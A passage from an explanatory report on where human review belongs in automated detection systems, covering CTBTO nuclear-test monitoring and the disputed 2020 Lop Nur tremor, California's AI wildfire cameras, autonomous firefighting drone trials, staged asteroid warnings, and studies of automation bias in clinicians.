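The network that watches for secret nuclear tests depends much more on human judgement than Jamaica's catastrophe bond, which pays out on a pressure reading whatever anyone thinks of the damage. Analysts check every event the network's software finds, and each government then decides whether any of them was a nuclear explosion. The analysts discard roughly 40% of the software's events and add others it missed, which make up about a fifth of the final list. In 2026 the United States accused China of a secret test, but the signals were too weak for this process to settle whether one had taken place.

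### What the network records

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has 187 signatories but is not in force, because 44 named countries must all ratify it first and some of them, including the United States and China, have signed but not ratified. A preparatory commission in Vienna (CTBTO) already runs the monitoring network. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the network's planned size as 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. At the end of 2025, 293 of the stations were certified.

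The network has four types of station. The 170 seismic stations record waves in the ground, 11 hydroacoustic stations record sound in the oceans, and 60 infrasound stations record very low-frequency sound in the air. The other 80 collect radioactive particles, and some also collect radioactive gases. A large chemical explosion can produce much the same waves as a small nuclear one, so radioactive material is the best proof that an explosion was nuclear. But a deep underground test may release very little of it.

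CTBTO gives its data and analyses to the signatories "for their assessment". It reports where and when an event happened, and each state judges what the event was. Belgium's national data centre, for example, reviewed 463 sets of particle measurements that CTBTO had flagged in 2023. Most had nothing to do with the treaty, and none clearly pointed to a nuclear explosion, according to the Belgian Foreign Ministry's *Summary of activities in 2023*.

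### From a signal to the reviewed bulletin

Software first searches each station's data for signals. It then has to work out which signals at different stations came from the same event, which is difficult when more than 100 earthquakes happen on a typical day. The table shows what CTBTO produces from the seismic and sound data.

| Product | Made by | Time after recording |
|---|---|---|
| First automatic list | Software | 1 hour |
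| Second automatic list | Software | 4 hours |
| Third automatic list | Software | 6 hours |
| Reviewed Event Bulletin | Analysts | Up to 10 days (48 hours once the treaty is in force) |
| Screened bulletin | Software | After the reviewed bulletin |

The second and third lists add data from auxiliary seismic stations and from infrasound, which travels slowly. Analysts then go through every event in the third list. According to CTBTO's *Waveform data processing and analysis*, they discard false events, correct locations, separate events that the software merged, and scan the data for events it missed. Graham and Le Bras, in *Twenty years of IDC Reviewed Event Bulletin (REB) statistics*, list a further review and a quality check after that.

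An event enters the reviewed bulletin only if at least three primary stations recorded it and the measurements have enough combined weight. This escalation threshold limits the analysts' workload, but it also excludes real events. In 2002, 4% of the events that analysts saved did not meet it. By 2022, after the CTBTO had added many stations, the share was 26%.

Screening removes events that are clearly natural. Explosions produce strong P-waves relative to their S-waves, while earthquakes usually produce relatively strong S-waves. Software also compares waves that travel through the Earth with those that travel along its surface, and rules out any event too deep for a bomb to have been placed there.

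Villagrán, Mialle and Graham found from 25 years of screening statistics that the software screens out only 32% of reviewed events as natural or non-nuclear. It does not consider another 35% because they are below magnitude 3.5, and 19% have too little data. The remaining 14% are tested but not ruled out. At the bulletin's long-run average of about 87 events a day, that is about 12 a day, nearly all of which must be ordinary earthquakes or mine blasts. The software's failure to rule out an event is therefore very weak evidence that it was a nuclear explosion.

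### How much the analysts change

Qorbani, Wang and colleagues give totals for June 1999 to May 2023 in *25 Years of Seismic, Hydroacoustic, and Infrasound Data Analysis at the CTBTO*. The third automatic list contained 1,270,000 events. Analysts saved 945,000 events, and 760,000 of these met the criteria for the reviewed bulletin.

The difference between the first two totals understates the analysts' work, because they also add events. Rambolamanana, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared the two lists in *Insights on Manually Added Events by IDC Analysts* and found that about 20% of saved events were missing from the automatic list. If that share held for the whole period, analysts added 189,000 events, kept 756,000 of the software's and discarded the other 514,000, or 40% of the automatic list. Some of the discarded events were not false alarms, because the software sometimes lists one real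 event twice.

The totals don't show how far analysts move the events they keep, but some corrections are large. Between January 2018 and April 2021, the highest magnitude was 6.7 in the automatic list and 6.3 in the analysts' list. One method that CTBTO staff use to compare lists treats two entries as the same event if they share at least two signals, their times are within two minutes of each other and their locations are within 20 degrees, or about 2,200 km. An analyst could therefore move an event from one country to another and the two entries could still count as a match.

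### NET-VISA

Global Association, the software that groups signals into events, dates from the 1990s. It divides the Earth into a grid and looks for signals whose timing fits an event in each cell. Its intended replacement, NET-VISA, searches for the set of events that best explains the signals from the whole network. It uses a model of how events produce signals, which includes how often events happen in each place, how likely each station is to detect them, how far measured arrival times tend to be off, and how often a station records a false signal. NET-VISA estimates most of these probabilities from the analysts' past event lists, so it is a form of machine learning, though not a neural network.

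NET-VISA scores each possible event by comparing how probable the data are with and without it. Suppose three stations have signals that are each ten times as likely if the event happened, and events in that area are rare enough to multiply the score by 0.05. The score is 10 × 10 × 10 × 0.05 = 50, so the software keeps the event. Suppose two other stations recorded nothing, although each had a 95% chance of detecting such an event. Each of these stations multiplies the score by another 0.05, and together they reduce it to 0.125. The three signals are then more likely to be a coincidence, so the software drops the event. The real calculation has many more terms.

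Le Bras, Kushida and colleagues (2017) reported that NET-VISA cut missed events by 40% in early tests. It did better in daily use between July 2018 and July 2019, when CTBTO compared both programs with the reviewed bulletin.

| | Global Association | NET-VISA |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed events missing from the automatic list | 30% | 14% |
| Automatic events missing from the reviewed bulletin | 56% | 53% |

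NET-VISA more than halved the missed events but barely reduced the number of events that did not make the bulletin. The second row includes real events that too few stations recorded, so it is not a pure false-alarm rate.

A model that assigns a higher probability to events where earthquakes have happened before might miss a test in a quiet region. The designers therefore gave every place on Earth some chance of an event. North Korea's 2013 test had an event score of 821.5, which included a penalty of only 12.7 for its location. A very small test would produce far less evidence to offset a penalty of that size.

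When NET-VISA's developers chose how many weeks of past data it should learn from, they gave a false event one tenth the weight of a missed one. Under the rule *p* > *F*/(*F* + *B*), this weighting would justify listing any event with a probability above about 9%. That threshold makes sense for a list that analysts will check, but it would be much too low to justify accusing a country.

Since January 2018, analysts have reviewed Global Association's list first, then NET-VISA's additional events. The number of events they saved rose by 4.6%, or about seven a day. In 2025 the signatories' technical working group approved NET-VISA's list as the analysts' new starting point, though CTBTO's report on that year gives no date for the switch. The approved version uses long-term averages. *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* (Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues, 2025)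 describes calculating these from five to ten years of data, whereas the earlier version relearned most of its seismic probabilities every week from the previous 60 days.

### The analysts' bulletin as the standard

These comparisons treat the analysts as correct, but analysts also miss events. In one test, CTBTO showed analysts 116 further events from NET-VISA, drawn from three days of data they had already finished. The analysts accepted 42 as real, all of which the usual comparison would have counted as the software's mistakes. Six of the 42 met the criteria for the reviewed bulletin.

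*International Data Centre* (2012) reports a similar result from waveform cross-correlation, a technique that searches for signals resembling those of an earlier event in the same place. Of 38 candidate events, each recorded by six or seven stations, reviewers confirmed 11 that were missing from the analysts' bulletin.

The standard also tends to favour whichever program supplies the analysts' first list, because they start from its events and may leave the borderline ones unchanged. Global Association supplied that list in 2018 and 2019, so NET-VISA's lead is probably real and may even be understated. Once analysts start from NET-VISA's list, the standard will tend to favour NET-VISA, which will also be learning from a bulletin based partly on its own output.

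Outside records can reduce this problem. CTBTO staff ran a test using 2013 events that dense local networks had located to within 5 km, and NET-VISA found more of them than either Global Association or the analysts did. The International Seismological Centre (ISC) also publishes a world bulletin that its own analysts review, but with a delay of about 24 months. Abdelrahman of King Saud University notes that part of CTBTO's reviewed bulletin appears on the ISC's public site within days. Outsiders can therefore compare the two bulletins. CTBTO could also have a second team analyse a few randomly chosen days each year without any automatic list.

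Recent machine-learning research has the same difficulty. *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (2026) presents a method for predicting which automatically detected events the analysts will keep, based partly on which stations should have detected an event but did not. The analysts' decisions serve as the correct answers in its data, so a perfect score would mean reproducing their errors too. The method could still save analysts time by putting doubtful events at the end of the queue.

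Other researchers work on the earlier step of finding signals. *Evaluating PhaseNet on Teleseismic Data with MsPASS* (2026) tests a neural network on distant earthquakes recorded by a US network, not on CTBTO data. It notes that such neural networks can perform poorly on signals unlike those they were trained on. This is a serious concern for test-ban monitoring because millions of earthquakes have been recorded but very few recent nuclear tests. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (Russell, 2017) describes a successor to NET-VISA that works directly from the recorded waves. The system found more small events at the same precision and cut the average location error by three-quarters, but it was still a research project in 2020.

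### The disputed tremor of June 2020

At 9:18 a.m. on 22 June 2020, station PS23 in Kazakhstan recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart, according to NDTV's *12 Seconds Apart*. US officials trace them to Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site, about 720 km from the station, and give a magnitude of 2.75.

On the normal schedule, the third automatic list was due by mid-afternoon. But an event recorded at only one station cannot enter the reviewed bulletin, and the software does not screen events below magnitude 3.5. North Korea's first test, in 2006, was a much easier case because it had a magnitude of 4.1 and the third automatic list already linked it to 13 signals.

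In February 2026, more than five years after the tremor, Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, publicly accused China of carrying out a nuclear test and hiding it by decoupling. This means setting off the device in a large underground cavity to weaken the waves. CTBTO replied that it had found nothing consistent with a nuclear explosion on that date. On 17 February another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, gave the tremor's magnitude and location and said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion.

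Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, then confirmed the two small events. He said the network can detect explosions equivalent to 500 tonnes of TNT or more and that both events were far below that level, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*. The data alone could not show the cause. China called the accusation groundless and said the United States wanted an excuse to resume its own testing.

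Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian monitoring institute, gave an independent view in NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). He said the wave pattern was consistent with an explosion, but the signal was weak and came from one station, so a natural event was still possible.

Yeaw and Dando could disagree even if they read the signal the same way. Suppose, for illustration, that the wave pattern is 20 times as likely from an explosion as from an earthquake. Someone who put the chance of an explosion at 1% before seeing the signal should raise it to 17%, while someone whose other intelligence already suggested 50% should raise it to 95%. Yeaw said he had looked at additional data, so he may have had reasons that CTBTO could not assess.

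In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, Kitov (2026) writes that the explosion may have been too small for the network to detect, CTBTO's data centre may have missed it, or it may not have happened. He proposes using cross-correlation to find weaker events, and adds that the network's threshold is too high to detect a weapon-sized explosion in a cavity.

A test with a known explosion would help to show what such a signal looks like. On 30 September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives underground to improve its detection of small nuclear tests (*US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*, The Straits Times, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) links the experiment to the accusation against China. Like the methane releases in Arizona, the experiment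 gives researchers a case where they know the right answer, but it cannot show what happened at Lop Nur in 2020.

### What it costs to separate detection from judgement

Leaving the judgement to states adds little delay by itself. States receive the first automatic list within an hour and can also get the raw data, so they need not wait for the analysts. The reviewed bulletin comes days after the automatic lists because of the human review. Tsunami warning centres cannot wait that long, and 22 states have agreements with CTBTO to use its data for warnings. The centres decide whether to warn people.

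The separation also protects the CTBTO. In February 2026 it could describe the signals without accusing either China or the United States of lying. If it had to declare violations, the member countries it might accuse would have a strong reason to interfere with its analysis or budget.

The drawback is that nobody is required to settle disputes. Inspectors could look for evidence on the ground, but the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force. The arrangement also depends on states being able to judge the data, and many lack the staff or equipment. With CTBTO's help, 17 states have set up or revived a national data centre since 2022. A country without one has to rely on another government's analysis or on outside experts.

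A faster system could use the same division of responsibility if the body responsible for acting made its judgement in advance. For earthquakes, USGS could supply the estimated shaking, and each state's emergency agency could choose the intensity at which its residents get a warning. After a bad warning, investigators could tell whether the estimate or the threshold was wrong. But this would not have prevented the false Nevada alert, because every agency would have applied its threshold to the same false readings.

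## Wildfire detection and automatic firefighting

A small wildfire may be out of control within half an hour, whereas an analyst can take days to review a suspected nuclear test. In California, software looks for smoke in images from about 1,300 cameras, and command-centre staff check its alerts and decide which crews to send. In June 2026, three teams in Alaska tested systems meant to find a fire and put it out with no person involved, but none won the competition's grand prize.

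### Looking for smoke from a hilltop

The University of California San Diego runs ALERTCalifornia, which puts cameras on peaks, phone masts and rooftops. The cameras usually work in pairs. One turns full circle every two minutes, and emergency staff can point the other where they choose, according to Infobae's *California utiliza inteligencia artificial y cientos de cámaras para detectar los incendios* (2026). In ideal conditions, a camera has a range of 96 km by day. Machine-learning software has searched the images for smoke since 2023.

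Cameras have no fixed minimum detectable fire size, because they mostly detect smoke rather than flames. A rotating camera can take up to two minutes to face a new fire, and the smoke may take longer to rise above a ridge. Puech, de Moor and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid drone-based wildfire detection at a fraction of current prevention spending*, calculated that 49.8% of the 2024 California fires in their data started within 10 km of a camera and 92.8% within 32 km. These figures are upper bounds on the share of fires the cameras could have detected, because the calculation ignores haze and hills, which can hide a fire at the bottom of a canyon from a camera on a nearby peak.

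Dust, fog and clouds cause false alarms. According to Rogers, in *Over 1,000 AI cameras help spot Calif. wildfires*, the developers had to teach the software to ignore steam from a geothermal field in Sonoma County. Pano AI, which runs its own camera network, once mistook a snow blower in Colorado for a fire.

An average detection rate can hide a weakness with faint smoke. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) tested two small neural networks with thresholds set to catch 95% of images containing fire or smoke. Both networks found more than 99% of images that showed fire and smoke together, but only 91% to 92% of those with smoke alone. Smoke is often the only sign in a fire's first minutes, when an alert is most useful.

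### Looking for heat from orbit

NASA's FIRMS service maps fires worldwide from satellite data. Its software uses fixed rules to flag pixels that are much hotter in the infrared than the land around them. Each satellite carrying VIIRS, the main instrument, passes over a given place about twice a day, and the data can take up to three hours to appear, though they arrive much sooner for the United States and Canada. FIRMS also uses weather satellites that image the Americas every ten minutes, but their pixels are about 2 km wide, so they detect only larger fires.

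FireSat, a project of the non-profit Earth Fire Alliance with Google and the satellite maker Muon Space, is meant to shorten the wait. Its first satellite, a test model, launched in March 2025. The developers plan more than 50 satellites, which would together image each place about every 20 minutes and use machine learning to compare new images with older ones. The table's figures for FireSat are the developers' targets.

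| | Hilltop cameras | FIRMS | FireSat, full network as planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time between looks | 2 minutes | About 12 hours for one VIIRS satellite | About 20 minutes |
| Smallest fire | Any with visible smoke | About 1,000 m² routinely for the older MODIS instrument, less for VIIRS | About 25 m² |
| Typical false alarms | Dust, fog, cloud, steam | Sun glint, hot bare ground, gas flares | No long record yet |

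Cloud can hide a fire from all three. XPRIZE, a foundation that runs prize competitions, tested satellite-based systems in New South Wales in April 2026 and gave five teams a total of $1.05 million. The results showed that technical gaps still hinder reliable real-time detection from space, according to XPRIZE (2026).

### From an alert to a fire engine

At 2:33 a.m. on 6 July 2025, the software flagged a fire near Auburn, in the foothills east of Sacramento. Nobody had called 911. Staff at the Grass Valley command centre of CAL FIRE, the state fire agency, checked the alert and sent engines. The crews put the fire out before it spread beyond roughly 84 m², an area usually too small for MODIS to detect even with a satellite overhead.

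All 21 of CAL FIRE's command centres get alerts from the AI cameras, and trained staff review every one, according to CAL FIRE's Phillip SeLegue in *AI Cameras Catch Fires Early* (Heydenfeldt, 2025). The staff have to rule out fog and farmers lawfully burning crop waste. If two cameras can see the smoke, the angles between them give its location. A fire chief then decides whether to only monitor the fire or to respond, with how many crews, and whether to use aircraft.

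However, the response begins before review ends. SeLegue told Climate Central that his agency trusts the system enough that "we're already starting the process of sending resources" when a detection arrives. Sending an engine early does little harm, because a dispatcher can turn it around if the smoke proves to be fog.

Staff can also use the cameras to check reports from people. When someone in Santa Barbara County reported a boat on fire, staff looked through the cameras and saw only thick sea fog, which the software had correctly not flagged.

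### How often the cameras beat the phone

In 2024, CAL FIRE's area had 7,553 wildfires. The cameras detected 1,668 of them (22%), including 636 before anyone called 911. Those 636 fires were 38% of the fires the cameras detected, which is the figure the agency gives, and 8% of all the wildfires.

Sources conflict on how many fires the cameras detected before the public reported them in 2025. SeLegue said in KBIA's *AI is watching for wildfire across the drought-stricken West* (2026) that there were 915. But a release from the camera maker Axis, carried in SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Camera Network Expands Wildfire Detection Across California*, quotes him as saying the system flagged 3,600 fires and was first more than half the time, which would be more than 1,800. The counts may use different definitions or cover different areas. Infobae, citing the New York Times, reports that the cameras were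 first for 51% of all California fires since 2023. That can't be right if they detected only 22% of CAL FIRE's fires in 2024, so the 51% is probably a share of the fires they detected.

Counting the fires that cameras detected first also does not measure how much time they gained. One fire near Fresno appeared on camera 20 minutes before the first call, but a ten-second lead would count the same. Microsoft claims a lead of up to two and a half hours, which is the company's best case rather than an average.

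These counts leave out false alarms. The cameras record about 10 million images a day. If the software wrongly flagged one image in a million, it would raise 10 false alarms a day, compared with fewer than five real fires a day at the 2024 rate. About 31% of its alerts would then be real fires. CAL FIRE could publish the actual figure, since its staff already decide which alerts to reject. Anyone can watch the live images, but outsiders can't calculate the figure because ALERTCalifornia limits the AI tool to trained command-centre staff and first responders.

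### Ten minutes without a person

The autonomous track of XPRIZE Wildfire asked teams to watch 1,000 km² for eight hours. The organisers would light up to three fires, and a system had to find each one and put it out within ten minutes of ignition. It also had to ignore decoys such as campfires and barbecues. People could set the system up but weren't supposed to intervene once the test began.

The distances alone make this hard. A circle of 1,000 km² has a radius of about 18 km. If detection and confirmation take five minutes, a drone based at the centre has to fly at more than 210 km/h to reach the edge in time, and it still has to put the fire out. A team can use several bases, but each needs its own drones.

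XPRIZE tested 13 systems in the field in late 2025 and chose five finalists, according to *Meet the Future of Autonomous Wildfire Response* (2026), a release from PG&E, one of the sponsors. Three finalists withdrew, and AURA Foresight, which combined two former semifinalist teams from the UK and Australia, took one of their places. The finals took place near Nenana, Alaska, in June 2026.

| Team | Method | Reported result | Award |
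|---|---|---|---|
| Anduril | Infrared tower, patrol aircraft, and drones dropping retardant balls | Missed its first two fires and tried a third | $1.2 million, plus $1 million for detection |
| Dryad Networks | 170 gas sensors in the forest, an observation drone and a water drone | Detected and verified a fire in "12 minutes or less" and hit it with suppressant (company's claim) | $800,000 |
| AURA Foresight | Cameras on raised platforms and off-the-shelf drones | Detected a fire within ten minutes | $500,000 |

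Mouallem, a reporter who attended the trial, describes Anduril's two misses in *How to win an XPRIZE*. The separate $1 million was for rapid and precise detection, so Anduril's third attempt presumably went better. Dryad Networks' *Dryad Wins International XPRIZE Wildfire Award for Autonomous Wildfire Detection and Suppression* (2026) does not claim that the drone put the fire out. If the company needed the full 12 minutes to detect and verify the fire, it had already missed the deadline for the whole task. XPRIZE's release and its account of the finals give no times or false-alarm counts for any team, so outsiders cannot compare the three.

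Camera and satellite detection are in daily use, but only parts of automatic suppression have been demonstrated, and only under test conditions. Dryad plans to trial its drones in real operations in 2027 and hopes to sell them in 2028.

During the test, a University of Alaska centre managed the airspace, volunteers stood by to put out any fire the machines missed, and the judges discussed with Anduril whether to continue. XPRIZE's *Finals Testing Recap* (2026) does not say who could recall a drone or stop a drop. Dryad says its drones work with "no human operator in the loop", which leaves open whether a person could still have stopped them.

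### A wrong drop and a late one

A drone sent to the wrong place can collide with an aircraft. In January 2025 a privately flown drone, unconnected to the firefighting, hit a water-dropping plane over the Palisades fire in Los Angeles, damaging its wing and grounding it. A firefighting drone would fly in the same low airspace, and a single collision could ground an aircraft that carries far more water than the drone.

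An automatic firefighting system could also attack a lawful burn. Crews light these fires to clear undergrowth, and they stand close to them. Dryad's suppression drone is designed to carry up to 100 litres of water, and a 100 kg load dropped from the air could seriously injure someone. The water might also put out part of a planned fire line, so that the fire no longer burns as the crew expected.

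The decoys in Alaska were a poor test of this risk. Software can learn to recognise a barbecue, but a planned burn can look exactly like a wildfire, since the main difference is that someone has permitted it. A drone would have to check a register of burn permits before dropping anything, and that register may be incomplete, as Ibama's records of forest-clearing permits were. A phone call to the local fire agency might identify permitted burns missing from the register.

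The case for letting a drone act without human approval is that it can put out only a very small fire, so a short delay could let the fire grow too big. Suppose one litre is enough for each square metre. A load of 100 litres then covers a circle with a radius of 5.6 metres. If the drone arrives ten minutes after ignition, it can put out a fire whose edge advances by up to 0.56 metres a minute. If a person takes one minute to approve the drop, the limit falls to 0.51. Requiring approval would therefore change the outcome only for fires that spread at a speed between those two limits.

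The drone can also take off while the person is checking, just as CAL FIRE starts sending crews before it has finished its review. The check then delays the drop only if it takes longer than the flight. It seems well worth having when the drone is carrying 100 kg of water over a site where people may be standing. The case for the check is weaker when lightning starts dozens of fires in a day and one supervisor has a queue of drops to approve, or when the drone loses its link in a remote forest. In those cases, an operator could let the drone act alone if the area is closed to people and aircraft, and have it turn back if not.

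### What aviation law requires of the pilot

US law already puts a person in charge of most of these flights. Under Part 107, the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) rules for small drones, every flight has a remote pilot in command, who is directly responsible for it and must be able to control the aircraft. Unless the FAA grants a waiver, the pilot must keep the drone in sight, give way to other aircraft and fly only one drone at a time. Nobody may drop an object in a way that creates an undue hazard to people or property. The FAA also restricts the airspace over many large wildfires, so drone operators need permission to fly there.

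Part 107 covers drones that weigh less than 25 kg with their load. A drone carrying 100 litres of water is far over that limit and needs a separate approval. In the European Union, drones in the category for low-risk flights may not drop any material, so a firefighting drone there also needs specific permission.

Under these rules, Wildfire Quest, a team of high-school students and professional drone companies in the XPRIZE finals, could not get FAA approval for its suppressant capsule. The team improvised with vacuum-sealed bags dropped through a trapdoor, then withdrew hours before its test. XPRIZE would not say why.

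In August 2025 the FAA proposed rules, called Part 108, for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. The rules would replace the individual pilot with an operations supervisor, who is responsible for the whole operation, and flight coordinators, who oversee the aircraft. This would make large fleets easier to run, but a coordinator watching many drones has less time to look at each fire.

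The number of drones each person supervises strongly affects the cost. In a simulation by Puech and colleagues, a $100 million network of 1,400 drones found 97.3% of California's fires from 2021 to 2024, and 74% within the first hour. The simulated drones only look for fires, and a fire counts as found once a drone is close enough. If a third of the drones were in the air at once, the rule of one drone per pilot would require about 470 pilots on every shift. With one person for every 20 drones, the network would need about 23. But if five of a supervisor's drones reported smoke in the same minute, the supervisor would have an average of 12 seconds for each report.

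## Setting thresholds and placing human review

The table compares the eight systems on the points that matter most when an operator sets a threshold or decides when to require human review. Jamaica's bond represents the disaster payments, and California's cameras represent the wildfire systems.

| System | Time to decide | Harm of a false action | Harm of a missed one | Can people undo it? | Who set the threshold | Where review sits |
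|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN methane alerts | Days | A wasted site visit | The leak continues | Easily | UNEP's team | Before the notice |
| US super-emitter rule (postponed) | Days to weeks | A compulsory investigation | The leak continues | The record, but not the cost | EPA | Before the notice, and again after a dispute |
| Brazil's land embargoes | Days for new clearing, months for old | Lost loans and sales | More forest lost | Slowly | Environment ministry and Ibama | Specialists before, the owner's defence after |
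| Brazil's farm credit rule | Weeks before sowing | A dearer loan, or none | Public money for illegal clearing | Slowly, perhaps after the season | Monetary council and environment ministry | At the bank, after listing |
| Earthquake warnings | Seconds | Needless alarm | Deaths and injuries | No | Google, or USGS and the alert channels | After the warning |
| Jamaica's catastrophe bond | Days to weeks | Investors lose money | Less cash after a storm | Within three business days (2021 terms) | The parties to the contract | Before the contract starts |
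| Test-ban monitoring | Days | A false accusation | A secret test goes unnoticed | Hardly | CTBTO for events, each state for accusations | Before, by analysts and then by states |
| California's fire cameras | Minutes | A wasted trip | A fire out of control | Easily, since crews can turn back | Software developers and fire chiefs | While the first engines set off |

### Where the systems depart from the formulas

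The opening section gave two conditions. An operator should act when the probability *p* that a finding is true exceeds *F*/(*F* + *B*), where *F* is the harm of acting on a false finding and *B* the benefit of acting on a true one. Review should come first when

(1 − *p*)*rF* > *pdB* + *c*,

where the reviewer removes a share *r* of the false alarms, a share *d* of the benefit disappears, and each review costs *c*.

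Earthquake warnings fit the rule easily. ShakeAlert's record of one false alert in 171 gives a *p* of 99.4%. With the opening section's other numbers for a fast case, review would be worthwhile only if a false warning did more than 130 times as much harm as a true one did good. Methane notices and test-ban analysis also fit, because there are days available for review and most of the software's raw findings need correction. CAL FIRE avoids much of the trade-off by sending engines while staff are still checking, which keeps *d* close to zero.

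EPA's planned threshold is much harder to justify. Its forms required about 98% certainty that a leak exceeded 100 kg an hour, which makes sense only if a mistaken notice does roughly 50 times as much harm as a correct one does good. But the typical mistake near 100 kg an hour would be to send a company to a real leak of 90 kg an hour.

Ibama's practice of imposing embargoes without asking owners first suits new clearing but probably not old clearing. In the earlier illustration, 3.8% of embargoes were wrong. Suppose a wrong embargo does as much harm as a correct one does good (100 each), owners' replies expose 80% of the mistakes, and the work of handling a reply counts as a loss of 1. Asking owners first then prevents 3.0 in harm per embargo. If the land would not come into productive use for three years, three weeks' notice loses about 2% of the benefit. The total loss, including handling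 replies, is 2.9, so asking first is slightly better. If clearing is still under way, the notice might lose 30% of the benefit. The total loss is then about 30, and Ibama should act at once.

Whether the credit rule is justified depends on the region. In the same illustration, 89% of the plots on the Amazon map were cleared illegally, enough to justify asking for papers if *F* and *B* are equal. Where half the clearing is lawful, the figure drops to 49% and the rule is not justified. An automatic permit check would delay nobody and, if it found 80% of the lawful clearings, would spare 78 of the 113 plots per thousand in the Amazon that were not cleared illegally.

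Jamaica and its investors had time for a review but left it out to avoid disputes over payment. Neither formula accounts for such disputes.

Neither formula covers an action that never happened, such as Malawi's missing payment or the loud warnings that ten million people in Türkiye needed. Finding those errors takes a separate check of cases where the software did not act.

### Staged thresholds and asteroid 2024 YR4

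An operator can set different thresholds for different actions, taking small steps on weak evidence and holding larger ones until the evidence is stronger. The international response to asteroids works this way, and asteroid 2024 YR4 gave it its first serious public test in almost two decades.

The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a worldwide group of observers and modellers, issues a warning when an object larger than about 10 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth. On 29 January 2025, it issued one for asteroid 2024 YR4, which had a 1.3% chance of impact, in *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025). A telescope in Chile had first reported the asteroid on 27 December 2024. It was probably 40 to 90 metres across, and at the larger end its blast could have caused damage up to 50 km away.

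The notice went to the UN's space office and to a planning group of space agencies. According to the European Space Agency (ESA), that group would advise the UN if the probability of impact stayed above 1%, and might begin to compare spacecraft missions. IAWN (2025) said it would send another notice if the probability passed 10%, the agreed threshold for planning on the ground, fell below 1%, or was still above 1% when the asteroid faded from view around April.

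| Date in 2025 | Probability of impact |
|---|---|
| 27 January | 1.2% |
| 29 January | 1.3% (first notice) |
| 18 February | 3.1% (peak) |
| 21 February | Below 1% |
| 23 February | 0.004%, or 1 in 26,000 |

IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) gave the all-clear on 24 February. Asteroid 2024 YR4 still had a small chance of hitting the Moon until observations by the James Webb Space Telescope reduced that chance to zero, as IAWN's *2024 YR4* page reported in March 2026.

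Geometry explains why the probability of impact rose before it fell. Astronomers knew only that the asteroid would be somewhere along a thin strip of space on the critical day. If every point on the strip is equally likely and Earth lies across it, the chance of impact is Earth's width divided by the strip's length. On this simplified picture, the strip was about 77 Earths long when the probability was 1.3% and 32 Earths long when it was 3.1%. New observations shortened the strip, so the probability rose while Earth was still on it and collapsed once the end of the strip had moved past Earth.

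If the probabilities are reliable, about 99 of every 100 warnings issued at 1.3% should end without an impact, so the January notice was not a false alarm in any useful sense. Today's probability must also equal the average of the probabilities that may later replace it, weighted by how likely each is. An asteroid at 1.3% therefore has at most a 13% chance of ever reaching 10% (13% of 10% is 1.3%), and most objects that trigger the first stage will never reach the second. Under the threshold rule, acting at 1% makes sense if the benefit is at least 99 times the harm, which is plausible when the action is a letter and some planning nearly eight years before the possible impact.

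*Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026) stresses the role of public image archives, which let astronomers search older images for the asteroid. Two agencies and a third group calculated the impact probability, which protects against an error in one group's software, though all three depended on the same pool of observations.

Ibama could also respond in stages. A fast satellite alert could trigger an order to stop clearing, and the full embargo, which affects loans and sales, could wait for the permit check. But stages help only if new evidence arrives between them. Further telescope observations were bound to settle the asteroid's path. The 2020 tremor near Lop Nur left only a weak record at one station, and there may never be more evidence. Google's quiet and loud earthquake alerts were also stages, but they failed in Türkiye because the software stopped collecting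 evidence after ten seconds.

### Whether reviewers catch the software's errors

Requiring human oversight is a popular answer to worries about automated decisions. Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require it for government algorithms and argued that they rest on an unexamined assumption that people can do the job. The evidence he reviewed suggested they cannot. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) is less pessimistic but sets three conditions: the errors must be detectable, the overseer must be able to recognise them, and the available intervention must work.

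A large part of the problem is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. Much of the experimental evidence comes from doctors reading medical images, which resembles an analyst reading a plume map, but the percentages from those experiments should not be assumed to apply unchanged.

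*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

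Other studies find far smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample and then saw an AI estimate. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%, while right advice corrected a wrong one in 29. Time pressure didn't make wrong advice overturn correct judgements more often, but the resulting errors seemed larger. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which only 0.6% of observations became less accurate after readers saw the AI's output.

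These results disagree partly because the percentages have different denominators. The pathology percentages are out of all cases, including the many where the software was right and could not have misled anyone, while the mammography percentages are out of only the cases where it was wrong. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports enough data to calculate both. Forty-six physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw an AI answer with cited sources and could change their own. Of all 736 decisions, 23 (3%) went from right to wrong. But in the 48 cases where the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, the physician gave up the correct answer 17 times (35%).

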